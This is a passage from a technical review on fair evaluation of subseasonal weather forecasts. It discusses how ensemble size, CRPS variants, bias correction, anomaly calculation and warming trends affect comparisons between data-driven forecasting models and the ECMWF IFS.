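Another way to compare models is to draw the same number of members from each. Fahad and Singh (2026) made both kinds of comparison in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*. Their hybrid system turns a four-member forecast from FIMr1p1, a US dynamical model, into 90 members. They tested it on 2021 to 2025 and averaged the improvement in ordinary CRPS over weeks 1 to 4.

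| Members (hybrid against FIMr1p1) | Lower CRPS for precipitation | Lower CRPS for temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| 90 against 4 | 32.2% | 34.0% |

About a third of the main reported gain for precipitation, and a quarter for temperature, came from the larger ensemble. Going from four members to 90 lowered the hybrid's CRPS by roughly 11 to 13 percent, while the same increase would have lowered a reliable ensemble's CRPS by about 19 percent. The smaller improvement makes sense because Fahad and Singh found that the hybrid's members were too close together, and such an ensemble gains less from extra members.

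They call the four-against-four comparison "ensemble-size matched, not unbiased". At equal size, the ordinary CRPS still favours the ensemble with less spread. Suppose the weather is normally distributed and one model has the right spread while another has only 80 percent of it. The second model's CRPS would be about 1 percent worse with very large ensembles, but about 3 percent better with four members each. The bias shrinks quickly as the ensembles grow, so equal samples of 50 members are usually good enough. With four or ten members, the evaluator should use both equal samples and a fair score.

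Neither method can be used on a system that predicts probabilities directly, such as QuantWeather, because it has no members. Its probabilities also contain no counting error, so comparing them with probabilities counted from 11-member IFS hindcasts would handicap the IFS by about 0.08 in RPSS, more than most subseasonal forecasts score in total. The comparison should use a fair score for the IFS or a much larger IFS ensemble.

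### Credit for cheap members

ECMWF could run about 20,000 AIFS-SUBS members with the energy needed for 101 IFS members. Schloer and colleagues suggest real-time ensembles of about 1,000. Whether to credit a low-energy model for its larger ensemble again depends on the claim being tested.

Ensemble size matters for the forecasts that users receive. Vitart and colleagues explain that ECMWF used its new supercomputer to run more IFS members more often, because experiments with grids as fine as 9 km showed no significant improvement in subseasonal skill. If a data-driven model needs even less computing per member, its users should benefit from larger ensembles too.

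The benefit of a larger ensemble is small, however, and can change which model scores higher only when their underlying skills are close. For a model with $S = 0.10$, going from 101 members to 1,000 adds 0.008 to the RPSS, and an infinite ensemble would add only 0.009. A data-driven model with 1,000 members would need an underlying skill of about 0.092 to match a 101-member IFS with an underlying skill of 0.10.

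Extra members help more for rare events, because the skill is lower but the counting penalty is about the same. In the signal-and-noise example, an ideal forecast of a week in the warmest twentieth had a Brier skill score of 0.026. Counting from 51 members would reduce the score to 0.007, compared with 0.016 for 101 members and 0.025 for 1,000. Leutbecher also finds that scores for the tails of the distribution are much more sensitive to ensemble size, and notes that this matters most to people who can prepare cheaply against large losses.

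Forecasters can also reduce a dynamical ensemble's counting error without new model runs, for example by combining the latest forecast with those from previous days into a lagged ensemble. Vitart and colleagues report that the best lagged ensemble for week 4 includes forecasts up to three days older than the latest one. The older members are less accurate, but the benefit of having more members outweighs the loss of accuracy. Combining three daily IFS runs gives about 300 members.

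Another way is to move the counted probabilities towards climatology. For a reliable ensemble, the best adjustment gives an expected skill of about

$$\frac{S^2}{S+(1-S)/M}$$

With $S = 0.10$, this raises the skill of an 11-member ensemble from 0.018 to 0.055, but it adds less than 0.001 with 101 members. A machine-learning correction tested on 11-member hindcasts could therefore triple the skill of the raw ensemble without learning anything about the weather, and most of that gain would disappear in live forecasts.

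Because of these alternatives, a lead that comes from using 1,000 members is weak evidence that the data-driven model represents the atmosphere better. Reporting both the fair score and the score for the full ensemble would show readers how much of the lead comes from ensemble size.

### Training with the almost fair CRPS

Ensemble size is also a problem when training data-driven models, because memory limits developers to a few members at a time. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the ECMWF model from which AIFS-SUBS developed. They trained a coarse version with four members and a finer one with two. With so few members, training on the ordinary CRPS would produce ensembles with far too little spread.

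The fair CRPS has a different weakness. Suppose three of four members match the outcome exactly and the fourth is wrong by a distance $d$. The average distance from the outcome and the pairwise term are both $d/4$, so they cancel. The fair CRPS is then zero however large $d$ is, and training does not push the fourth member toward the outcome. Exact matches would be rare with high-precision numbers, but developers often train with low-precision arithmetic to save memory and time, which makes exact matches more likely.

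Lang and colleagues therefore mix the two scores:

$$\text{afCRPS} = \alpha\,\text{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CRPS}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

This mixture is called the almost fair CRPS. In the example, the ordinary CRPS is $d/16$, so the mixture penalizes the stray member by $d/320$. The mixture slightly favors too little spread, as much as the ordinary CRPS would with $M/(1-\alpha)$ members, which is 80 when training uses four members and 40 when it uses two.

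AIFS-CRPS is trained with members in groups of four, but when it makes a forecast, each member runs independently of the others. The fair CRPS is therefore a suitable score for it and for AIFS-SUBS, which uses the same approach.

### When members depend on one another

The general formula for how a score changes with ensemble size requires only that the members be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change their joint statistical properties. A lagged ensemble violates this condition because its older members are less accurate. Fairness in Ferro's sense usually also requires the members to be independent draws given the starting state. Ferro shows that fair scores exist for some kinds of dependence but not for others, and that an evaluator cannot make the score fair by estimating the dependence from the ensemble being tested.

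Members from separate model runs are close enough to independent. Post-processing can change that, if it corrects each member by looking at the rest. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows how this misleads the fair CRPS. He starts with a simple correction that moves the ensemble mean $\bar x$ and stretches the members around it:

$$\hat x_k = b\,\bar x+c\,(x_k-\bar x)$$

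He applies it to simulated forecasts that are already perfectly reliable, with signal and noise of equal variance. The right answer is to leave them alone, with $b = c = 1$. Choosing $b$ and $c$ to minimize the expected fair CRPS gives something else:

| Members | Fair CRPS before | Fair CRPS after | Spread divided by error of the mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
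| 50 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.02 |

The last column, which allows for ensemble size, should be 1. With three members, stretching improves the score by 21 percent but makes the ensemble severely underconfident. Stretching multiplies the distances between members by $c$ but increases their distances from the outcome by less, because the members all share the error of the ensemble mean, which stretching does not increase. The fair CRPS subtracts half the distance between members on the assumption that they are independent, so stretching improves the score.

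Using the ordinary CRPS instead does not solve the problem. The spread then matches the error, but the members vary too little from one forecast to the next, with only 69 percent of the observed variance when there are three members. Roberts finds no good compromise when predictability is low, as it usually is in subseasonal forecasting.

Roberts then tested a neural network, PoET, on real forecasts. PoET uses attention across the ensemble, which lets each member's correction depend on the values of all the others. He trained it to correct weekly temperature in IFS hindcasts from 1959 to 2017, once with nine members and once with three chosen at random from the nine. Both versions lowered the fair CRPS on later years. The nine-member version had about 20 percent too much spread. The three-member version had a spread 2.8 times its error, and both were about ten times as large as in the raw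 forecasts.

A second test compared the nine-member version's results on ensembles of different sizes from 2018 to 2023. Roberts measured anomalies from each system's own climatology. On 288 nine-member forecasts, the network seemed to improve weeks 2 to 6 significantly. On 24 forecasts with 100 members, the gain disappeared, and the corrected anomalies seemed slightly worse than the uncorrected ones. The size of this loss is uncertain with so few forecasts, but the gain disappeared as the simple example predicts. The problem came from the score rather than from memorized weather, so testing on unseen years did not reveal it.

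Roberts's remedy is an alternative network, a "trajectory transformer", that corrects each member using the six weeks of that member's own forecast and nothing from the other members. It gave nearly the same results whether he trained it with three members or nine, and whether he applied it to nine or 100. It reduced the IFS's temperature biases and kept the spread close to the error. Once he had removed average errors, however, it improved the fair CRPS very little, and in week 1 it made the anomalies slightly worse. He presents it to show that a correction can be independent of ensemble size, and does not propose it for operational use.

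Roberts advises checking reliability separately before treating a sample CRPS as definitive for any post-processed ensemble. For a method that couples members, the check should compare the spread with the error of the ensemble mean, and the total variance of the members with that of the observations. Repeating the correction on ensembles of different sizes also helps, since a real gain in the underlying forecast should remain at each size. Developers who intend the method for a 101-member live forecast should test it with 101 members and score the probabilities users would receive.

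## Bias correction and the strength of the baseline

A data-driven model can beat the IFS simply because the evaluator used raw IFS output, which still contains systematic error. Forecasting centres correct this error before they issue a forecast. At subseasonal range the error can be larger than the predictable signal, so the choice between a raw and a debiased baseline can decide which system wins.

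### Drift and the raw forecast

Dynamical models drift because their treatment of clouds, rain, soil and small-scale mixing is approximate. Over several weeks, the simulated weather moves towards the climate the model would settle into if it ran for years. The resulting bias depends on the season, the region and the lead time. In a seasonal forecast, it can be as large as normal year-to-year variation, according to ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017).

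Even a moderate bias greatly lowers a probability score. In the signal-and-noise example, an ideal forecast had an RPSS of 0.058 for quintiles. A warm bias of a quarter of the standard deviation of weekly temperature reduces the score to about 0.02, and a bias of half a standard deviation reduces it to about −0.08. With the larger bias, the model still distinguishes warm weeks from cold ones as well as before, but it scores worse than climatology.

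For this reason, centres do not offer raw subseasonal output as the forecast. ECMWF's user guide page *Sub-seasonal forecast* describes the products as weekly anomalies relative to the model climatology. According to ECMWF, this partly corrects them for bias and drift.

A data-driven model gets much of the same correction during training, which penalizes any average difference from ERA5. Evaluators usually score the forecasts against ERA5 as well. A win over the raw IFS may therefore show only that training removed a kind of error that ECMWF removes with hindcasts.

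However, training does not remove all bias, and an average error that is tiny after one step can build up over dozens. When Schloer and colleagues ran AIFS-ENS-v2, ECMWF's medium-range data-driven ensemble, out to weeks 3 and 4, it developed strong biases, which they attribute to its six-hour time step and finer grid. Scoring raw output can therefore put a data-driven model at a disadvantage too.

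### Debiasing with model quintiles

For forecasts in five categories, the standard correction replaces the category boundaries. Guan and colleagues applied ECMWF's procedure to the IFS as follows:

1. Take the latest hindcast date that is no later than the date of the forecast, together with the four hindcast dates before it and the four after it.
2. Collect the hindcast values for the same place and lead time from 11 members in each of the past 20 years. Nine dates give 9 × 20 × 11 = 1,980 values.
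3. Sort the values and find the four boundaries that divide them into five equal groups.
4. Count the share of the new forecast's members that falls into each group.

The evaluator sorts the real week into a category using separate boundaries calculated from past observations. An ensemble member in the model's warmest fifth counts as a forecast of the warmest fifth of observations, even if the two fifths begin at different temperatures.

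The town from the earlier example shows the difference. Its real average for the week is 6 °C, while hindcasts made four weeks ahead average 8 °C. Suppose that observed and hindcast weekly temperatures both have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, and that 100 members of a new forecast average 9 °C with a standard deviation of 2.4 °C.

| | Boundaries (°C) | Coldest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Warmest fifth |
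|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed boundaries (raw forecast) | 3.9, 5.4, 6.6, 8.1 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 19% | 65% |
| Model boundaries (debiased forecast) | 5.9, 7.4, 8.6, 10.1 | 10% | 15% | 18% | 25% | 32% |

Most of the raw forecast's confidence in a very warm week came from the model's bias. Model boundaries also correct a climate that varies too much or too little from week to week, because the boundaries then lie further apart or closer together. They do not correct overconfidence, so if the members of each forecast agree too closely, debiasing does not change that.

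The number of hindcast values used to set the category boundaries differs between evaluations. ECMWF's guide gives 1,100 for its products. For its real-time competition, ECMWF lists 440 for the benchmark with the IFS's hindcast set-up (11 members and the last 20 years) and between 120 and 336 for the other dynamical models. If the values are independent, random error in boundaries estimated from $n$ values lowers the RPSS by about $1/n$, which is 0.008 for 120 values, 0.002 for 440 and 0.001 for 1,100. A small set of hindcasts therefore weakens a baseline slightly, but far less than a large uncorrected bias does.

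### Probabilistic bias correction

Model quintiles are only one way to correct a forecast. In 2023 Soukayna Mouatadid and colleagues published adaptive bias correction, a machine-learning method that corrects single-valued subseasonal forecasts. Guan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that method, extended it to probabilistic forecasts. Their probabilistic bias correction adjusts the cumulative probability $F_k$ that the week's value will fall below boundary $k$. It makes two corrections in parallel and averages them.

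The first component, Debias++, adds the average past error of the probability itself:

$$F_k^{\text{new}} = F_k + \overline{(O_k - F_k)}$$

Here $O_k$ is 1 if the observed week fell below the boundary and 0 otherwise. The average covers past forecasts and hindcasts from the previous 20 years for similar times of year. The window extends 14, 28 or 35 days on either side of the target date, whichever worked best over the preceding three years.

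In the example, the raw forecast gives a 35 percent chance that the week falls below the highest observed quintile boundary. The hindcasts would fall below it about 52 percent of the time and real weeks 80 percent, so Debias++ adds 28 points, raising the forecast to 63 percent. That leaves a 37 percent chance of a week in the warmest fifth, compared with 32 percent from model quintiles and 65 percent from the raw count.

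The other component, Persistence++, fits a regression for each place and boundary:

$$F_k^{\text{new}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_k + \beta_2 O_k^{\text{recent}} + \beta_3 O_k^{\text{earlier}} + \beta_4 F_k$$

$C_k$ is how often weeks at that time of year fell below the boundary over the previous 20 years. The two $O_k$ terms record whether two recent weeks did so. Where the IFS has had little skill, the fit gives its forecast a small weight $\beta_4$ and relies more on the other terms. A final step corrects inconsistent results from either component, such as a lower probability of falling below a higher boundary.

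Guan and colleagues tested the method on 939 weeks starting on a Monday or Friday between 2016 and 2024. They retrained it for every forecast date, using only observations that would have been available by then. The table gives the RPSS for weeks 3 and 4. The last column is calculated from the gains they report.

| Variable | Raw IFS | Debiased IFS | IFS with probabilistic bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
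| Temperature over land | below 0 | 0.07–0.10 | about 0.09–0.13 |
| Sea-level pressure | below 0 | 0.06–0.11 | about 0.08–0.13 |
| Precipitation over land | 0.023 | near 0 | about 0.07 |

The raw IFS is worse than climatology for temperature and pressure, so a model that beats it on these variables may still be worse than climatology. Standard debiasing makes the IFS useful for both variables, but it removes nearly all of the small skill that the raw forecast has for precipitation. The strongest simple baseline is therefore the debiased IFS for temperature and pressure, and the raw IFS for precipitation.

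Probabilistic bias correction outperformed both on every variable. Compared with the debiased IFS, it raised the score in 98 percent of grid cells for precipitation and in about 90 percent for the other two variables, and it improved the global scores in every season. Most of the improvement over standard debiasing came from the Persistence++ component, which on its own significantly outperformed the debiased IFS on everything except pressure in week 4. Debias++ gave smaller gains.

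Little of the temperature gain comes from moving the probabilities towards climatology to offset the error in estimating them by counting ensemble members. For a reliable 51-member ensemble with a measured skill of 0.07, the best such adjustment would add about 0.003, while the correction added 0.02 or more. The rest must come from information in recent observations and past frequencies, or from correcting errors that remain when using model quintiles, such as overconfidence.

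A data-driven model that leads the debiased IFS by 0.02 on temperature might therefore only match an IFS forecast with a better correction. The corrected IFS also outscored FuXi-S2S, whose developers had reported better results than the IFS. The same correction can help data-driven models. It raised the average RPSS of AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025 across the three variables from 0.03 to 0.06. That result and the IFS scores in the table come from different years, so they don't show which model is better after correction.

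### Why debiasing may hurt rainfall forecasts

Guan and colleagues do not explain why standard debiasing lowers the precipitation score, as it also did in their flood test. In their own method, they give IFS probabilities to Persistence++, counted with model boundaries for temperature and pressure but with observed boundaries for precipitation. Two possible causes of the lower score lie in the scoring procedure, but apparently no one has tested either.

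Dry weeks could cause the loss. Where half of all weeks have no rain, the two lowest observed boundaries are both zero, which gives false skill to any forecast that never goes below them. The raw forecast gains this false skill automatically because rainfall cannot be negative.

The debiased forecast can lose this free credit if the model produces a little drizzle in weeks that are dry in ERA5, because the model's own two lowest boundaries are then above zero. On average, 20 percent of its members fall below the first boundary and 40 percent below the second, so the forecast receives the same penalty as climatology. If half-dry places made up 9 percent of the evaluated land, the free credit alone could raise the raw forecast's global RPSS by about 0.023, ignoring counting error.

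The opposite error is also possible. Suppose nearly half of the hindcast weeks at some place have no rain, while real weeks there almost always have some. The two lowest model boundaries are then zero, so the debiased forecast always gives zero probability of rainfall below them. Real rainfall is below the corresponding observed boundaries in 20 and 40 percent of weeks, which would lower the local RPSS by about 0.25.

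How ties are handled also matters here. In a place where half the weeks are dry, the rule that Guan and colleagues use puts a dry week in the third category, while the formula in Schloer and colleagues puts a dry ensemble member in the first.

Random error in the observed boundaries could have a similar effect everywhere, including in wet places. The boundaries come from 100 ERA5 values, five overlapping weeks in each of 20 years. For rainfall, these hold roughly as much information as 40 independent weeks. Suppose the lowest boundary is too high by chance, so that 25 percent of future weeks will fall below it instead of 20 percent. A model with a realistic rainfall climate will also put about 25 percent of its members below that boundary. The debiased forecast will put 20 percent below its own boundary, because it doesn't use the observed one.

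On average, a forecast that allows for these random errors gains about $1/n$ in RPSS, where $n$ is the number of independent weeks. For $n = 40$ that is 0.025, close to the whole difference between the raw and debiased scores for precipitation. Temperature and pressure forecasts would gain in the same way, but their biases evidently lower their scores by much more than this.

Evaluators could check both explanations with a forecast that contains no information about the coming weather. For each place and time of year, they would calculate how often IFS hindcasts fall below the observed boundaries and issue those frequencies as the forecast every year. If this constant forecast scored about 0.02 for precipitation, the raw IFS's advantage would come from describing the rainfall climate better than the 20 percent reference. Scoring wet places separately would show how much of that advantage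 depends on dry weeks.

The answer matters because data-driven models most often appear to win on precipitation. In ECMWF's live competition, Talib and colleagues found that the best data-driven and hybrid systems made few significant gains over the IFS except on precipitation. The competition's IFS benchmark is debiased with model quintiles, so on rainfall these systems may have had to beat a forecast little better than climatology. Other dynamical models are even weaker baselines. In an earlier comparison covering July 2024 to June 2025, Talib and colleagues found that most of six operational models scored below climatology on precipitation, even after a correction for ensemble size.

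These wins may still be real. Schloer and colleagues calculated the boundaries for their AIFS-SUBS entry from its own hindcasts, so its significant lead in week 3 did not come from using observed boundaries. But a win over the debiased IFS alone does not show that machine learning predicts rainfall better. Evaluators would also need to score the raw IFS and a better-corrected IFS on the same weeks. In the 2016 to 2024 test, the raw IFS scored 0.023 and the better-corrected IFS scored about 0.07.

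### AIFS-CRPS with and without its bias

Lang and colleagues showed how much of a data-driven model's lead can come from its smaller bias. They ran 260 forecasts with the coarser version of AIFS-CRPS, the forerunner of AIFS-SUBS, starting one each week from 2018 to 2022. Each forecast had eight members and ran for 46 days. They compared these forecasts with eight members of each IFS hindcast for the same dates, so neither ensemble size nor the choice of dates could favour one model. They scored both models against ERA5 with the fair CRPS.

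The weekly averages were scored twice, first as raw values and then as anomalies from each model's own climatology. On the raw values, AIFS-CRPS beat the IFS for a range of variables at the surface and in the lower atmosphere, most clearly in the tropics. The improvement in average climate was often small in absolute terms. For tropical temperature at an altitude of about 12 km, the error was only about 0.1 °C lower than the IFS's. Temperatures there vary little from week to week, so even a small bias can noticeably affect the score.

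Much of the lead disappeared when the models were compared on anomalies. AIFS-CRPS still did considerably better for many variables in weeks 2 and 3. After that the two models had very similar skill, except that AIFS-CRPS was somewhat worse in the tropics in week 6. It was significantly worse in the stratosphere. AIFS-CRPS predicted the wind part of the MJO better than the IFS, and a smaller average bias cannot directly explain that gain because the MJO index uses anomalies.

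Judged by anomaly scores, AIFS-CRPS was better than the physics-based model for the first two or three weeks and about level with it afterwards. The raw scores alone would have suggested a broad advantage at subseasonal range. Lang and colleagues regard the anomaly scores as the better guide to live forecasts, because centres issue these forecasts as anomalies or as probabilities relative to hindcasts.

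Even the narrower claim may be slightly too strong. Lang and colleagues describe 2018 to 2022 as out-of-sample, but they also say the final stage of training used data from 2016 to 2023. Unless the version they tested skipped that stage, it had trained on weather from all five test years. Any effect of this overlap would have favored AIFS-CRPS, so the near-tie after week 3 is the more trustworthy part of the result.

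### Calculating anomalies without distorting the ensemble

How an evaluator calculates anomalies can create a false difference between two models. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the members matches the error of the ensemble mean, after allowing for ensemble size. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024) show in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* that two common ways of calculating anomalies break this match even when the forecasts are perfect.

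Both methods subtract one average, taken over all members and years, from every member. They subtract a separate average from the observations. The difference between the methods is whether the averages include the year being scored. Subtracting the same number from every member leaves the spread unchanged, but the averages contain random error, and this changes the apparent error of the forecast. For a perfectly reliable ensemble and $n$ years of hindcasts, the results are:

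| Years in the averages | Spread divided by error | 20 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including the year being scored | $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| All except the year being scored | $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The ratio should be 1 in every case. If the averages include the year being scored, part of that year's error cancels, and the ensemble appears to have too much spread. If the averages exclude that year, their random error adds to the forecast error, so the ensemble appears overconfident, and widening it in response would make a perfect system worse.

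Roberts and Leutbecher confirmed this with IFS hindcasts from 240 start dates between 2001 and 2020. They treated nine members as the forecast and a tenth as the truth, so both came from the same model. The raw values gave a ratio close to 1. Both common methods moved it away from 1 in the expected directions, and moved it further with five years of hindcasts than with 20.

Their remedy is to give each member its own climatology. If $x_{k,j}$ is the value for member $k$ in year $j$, its anomaly is

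$$d_{k,j} = x_{k,j} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j} x_{k,i}$$

Member 3 in 2009, for example, is measured against the average of member 3 in the other years. Although member 3 has no special connection from one year to the next, its climatology now contains one value per year, as the observed climatology does, so both have the same amount of random error. The ensemble mean stays the same, and the spread now grows by the same factor as the error, which brings their ratio back to 1.

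This change has little effect on the probabilistic score. Roberts and Leutbecher found that, for a perfect ensemble, it improved the CRPS by less than 0.5 percent with five years of hindcasts and by almost nothing with 20. On real IFS hindcasts, it improved the score for some variables and worsened it for others, because the forecasts were not perfectly reliable. It is also harder to use in live forecasting, where the ensemble has many more members than the hindcasts.

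It matters far more whether the averages include the year being scored, for the reason given in the discussion of test years. An evaluator should never compare one model's score from the first method with another model's score from the second.

The number of years must also match between the two models. Leaving out the scored year multiplies the squared error by about 1.05 with 20 years of hindcasts and by about 1.25 with five. A data-driven model with five unseen years would therefore look much worse than an equally good IFS with 20. Lang et al. and Schloer et al. avoided these problems by using separate climatologies for each member, leaving out the year being scored, and testing both models on the same five years.

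### Applying the same correction to both systems

Both systems should receive the same correction. Each model needs its own hindcasts because each has its own bias, but the method, the years and the number of values should match. If the data-driven forecast also gets a learned correction, the IFS should get one too. Otherwise the test cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of the model.

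The comparison should also include a dynamical forecast with a simple correction. Model quintiles are the natural choice for temperature and pressure. For precipitation, the evaluator should add the raw forecast and perhaps a simple probability shift like the one in Debias++. If only one of these serves as the baseline, the evaluator should choose it using earlier years, because picking the best of several on the test weeks would inflate the IFS's score through luck.

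One objection to this rule is that a small bias is an advantage, and debiasing both models hides it. Someone who feeds forecasts into a river flow model needs realistic rainfall amounts, not just a probability for each fifth of the range. If they lack the hindcasts or expertise to correct the IFS themselves, a data-driven model with less bias could be the better choice even if its anomalies are no more accurate. Schloer and colleagues handled this well by reporting bias and anomaly skill separately.

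Debiasing also does not remove every error that a bias causes. If a model puts the jet stream too far south, storms in its forecasts may take the wrong tracks, and subtracting the average error afterwards will not correct those tracks. The resulting errors remain in the anomalies and lower the model's score.

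## The reference forecast, warming and averaging

A weak reference forecast raises a skill score without any improvement in the forecast being tested. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, lists random chance, persistence and climatology as the usual references. Evaluators of subseasonal forecasts also use the dynamical model as a reference.

A persistence forecast assumes that the latest anomaly will continue. Damped persistence first shrinks the anomaly according to how well such anomalies have lasted. The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a year-long real-time contest described in *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018), used damped persistence and a debiased US dynamical model as its benchmarks.

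Suppose that weekly anomalies have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 with those three weeks earlier. Repeating the old anomaly then gives a squared error of $2(1-0.2) = 1.6$, while damping it gives $1-0.2^2 = 0.96$. A forecast with a squared error of 0.93 has a very different skill score against each reference:

| Reference | Squared error of the reference | Skill of the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
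| Persistence | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Climatology | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Damped persistence | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| A debiased dynamical model | 0.92 | −0.01 |

Beating undamped persistence is almost no evidence of skill at subseasonal range, because climatology also beats it easily. Using the dynamical model as the reference shows directly which model is better, but not whether either one beats climatology. Schloer and colleagues used the IFS this way in their hindcast test.

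If an evaluator scores models A and B on the same cases and sums the errors before dividing, the gap in skill is

$$SS_A - SS_B = \frac{S_B - S_A}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A different reference forecast changes the size of this gap but not its sign. Changing the category boundaries, however, changes the models' errors and can change which model scores better.

### Which years define normal

The most common reference is climatology, but evaluators calculate it from different years. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives a 30-year average as the usual standard. The Rodeo used 1981 to 2010, as did *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which describes the forerunner of probabilistic bias correction. ECMWF's competition uses the previous 20 years.

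A climatology built from too few values has random error that makes it easy to beat. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, treats the observations for one calendar day in the previous 30 years as a 30-member ensemble. By the rule for ensemble size, the CRPS of this reference is about one-thirtieth too high, so a forecast of the exact climatology would have a skill score of 0.03 against it. The study therefore added the two days on either side of each date, which improved the reference forecast. A much wider window would start to mix seasons.

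Using more years also reduces the random error, but in a warming climate the older years are out of date. *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (Wulff, 2022) points out that, for forecasts in categories, assuming a stable climate affects both the reference forecast and the category boundaries.

### How much skill warming can create

Suppose that weekly temperature at some place is normally distributed, and that warming has moved the whole distribution up since the reference period. A forecaster knows the size of this shift and nothing else. The forecast is the same every year, with these probabilities for the old quintiles:

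| Shift, in standard deviations | Coldest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Warmest fifth | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 13.7% | 17.0% | 19.4% | 22.2% | 27.7% | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 13.6% | 17.7% | 23.1% | 36.6% | 0.13 |

For the larger shift, the forecaster's expected RPS is 0.729 and the uniform reference's is 0.838, so the skill score is $1 - 0.729/0.838 = 0.13$. The debiased IFS scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature in weeks 3 and 4, so a forecaster with no information about the coming weeks could appear to beat it.

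Real shifts depend on the reference period and on how variable the local weather is. If a place warms by 0.3 °C per decade, the same forecaster would get the following scores in 2025:

| Reference years | Warming since the middle of the period | RPSS if weekly temperature has a standard deviation of 2.5 °C | RPSS if it is 1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–2010 | 0.89 °C | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 2005–2024 | 0.32 °C | 0.01 | 0.05 |

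A standard deviation of 1 °C is more typical of the tropics, where most subseasonal skill is found. Using the trailing 20 years as the reference removes most of the problem, but the remainder is large enough to affect a close comparison.

The correlation used in the Rodeo has the same weakness, because it does not subtract the average anomaly over the test weeks. If the test weeks at one place average half a standard deviation warmer than 1981–2010, forecasting "slightly warmer" every week gives a correlation of $0.5/\sqrt{1+0.5^2} = 0.45$. This forecast would earn no credit under an ordinary correlation over time, because it never changes.

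*Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* used synthetic forecasts and outcomes to show that measured skill increased with the share of variance that the trend explained, even when the simulated trends contained errors. The effect also appears in real seasonal forecasts. Barnston (2010) found that temperature forecasts scored better than precipitation forecasts partly because they correctly favoured the above-normal temperatures associated with warming, although not strongly enough.

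### Which models benefit

A data-driven model can learn the shift from its training data, and if developers train it mainly on recent years, its forecasts will tend toward the recent climate. It can also infer the shift from its inputs. S2S-JEPA, for example, receives the past week's weather as anomalies from a fixed 1979–2018 climatology, so a typical recent week appears warm. In his presentation *Influence of Trends on S2S Temperature Prediction*, Cheng warns that any data-driven method is prone to learning warm biases and long warm spells from such anomalies.

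Post-processing can also benefit from warming, because a regression on recent observations captures the recent shift toward the warm categories. Part of the temperature gain that Guan and colleagues report could therefore come from warming. Part of the IFS's skill could too, because the model starts from today's warm ocean and soil while its quintile boundaries come from hindcasts of the past 20 years. The trend distorts the comparison only to the extent that one system captures more of it than the other.

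Somebody planning for 2025 with temperatures from 1981 to 2010 could easily account for the warming by using newer averages, without a forecasting model. A forecast that includes the warming would give them the same benefit, which one could call real skill. Risbey, Squire and Baldissera Pacchetti (2022), in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, distinguish this skill, which comes from changing influences on the climate, from skill that comes from the starting state. A claim about subseasonal forecasting is about skill from the starting state.

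### Removing the trend

A trend-aware reference replaces the 20 percent probability for every category with the shifted probabilities. A forecaster who knows only the shift then gets a skill score of zero and no longer appears to beat climatology. The new reference doesn't change how two models rank, because their errors stay the same, so a model that has learned about the warming will still score higher than one that hasn't.

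To compare the models' skill apart from the warming trend, the evaluator has to remove the trend from the forecasts and the observations before setting the boundaries. *S2S-JEPA* does this for temperature by subtracting a separate linear trend from each system and from the observations. With the trends removed, the IFS led 0.092 to 0.079 in week 3, and S2S-JEPA led 0.043 to 0.031 in week 6. A better estimate of steady warming is therefore unlikely to explain S2S-JEPA's lead in week 6.

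Removing a trend has a cost, however, because a trend estimated from a few years is noisy. With one independent value per year and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ years has a random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. For a straight line fitted to the same years and extended by one year, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{4n+2}{n(n-1)}$$

which is roughly four times as large. For 20 years the two values are $0.05\sigma^2$ and $0.22\sigma^2$. The trend-adjusted reference is more accurate only if the climate has shifted by more than about 0.4 standard deviations since the middle of those years. Neither place in the table above has shifted that far since the middle of 2005–2024. A line fitted to 40 or more years, or to a whole region, would be much less noisy.

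This is why Chenyu Dong and Gianmarco Mengaldo, who developed S2S-JEPA, did not remove trends from pressure and precipitation in their main results. When they tried removing them, S2S-JEPA did better relative to the IFS, mainly because the IFS scores fell markedly. They attribute the fall to noise in the extended precipitation trend, not to a difference in forecast skill. Their main results therefore use the comparison less favourable to S2S-JEPA, which makes its remaining lead on precipitation more believable.

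### Reference years that overlap the test

*Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) examined a related problem in El Niño forecasts. The study tested nine dynamical models on the years 1999–2016 and calculated the forecast anomalies in several ways. One method measured each model against its own climatology for 1982–1998, as a live forecaster could have done. Another used its climatology for the test years, which would not yet have been available.

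At a lead of six months, almost all the models did better with the climatology from the test years. For the models most affected, the version using it was closer to the observations in about 80 percent of comparisons. Two models ranked among the best by one method and among the worst by the other, so treating every model the same way did not make the comparison reliable.

The usual remedy is to leave the year being forecast out of the climatology. Risbey and colleagues left out as many as seven years around each forecast, with almost no effect. The remaining test years still contain information about how the climate and the model's bias have changed since the earlier period. In one model, anomalies measured against the earlier climatology were about 1 °C too warm, twice the threshold for an El Niño.

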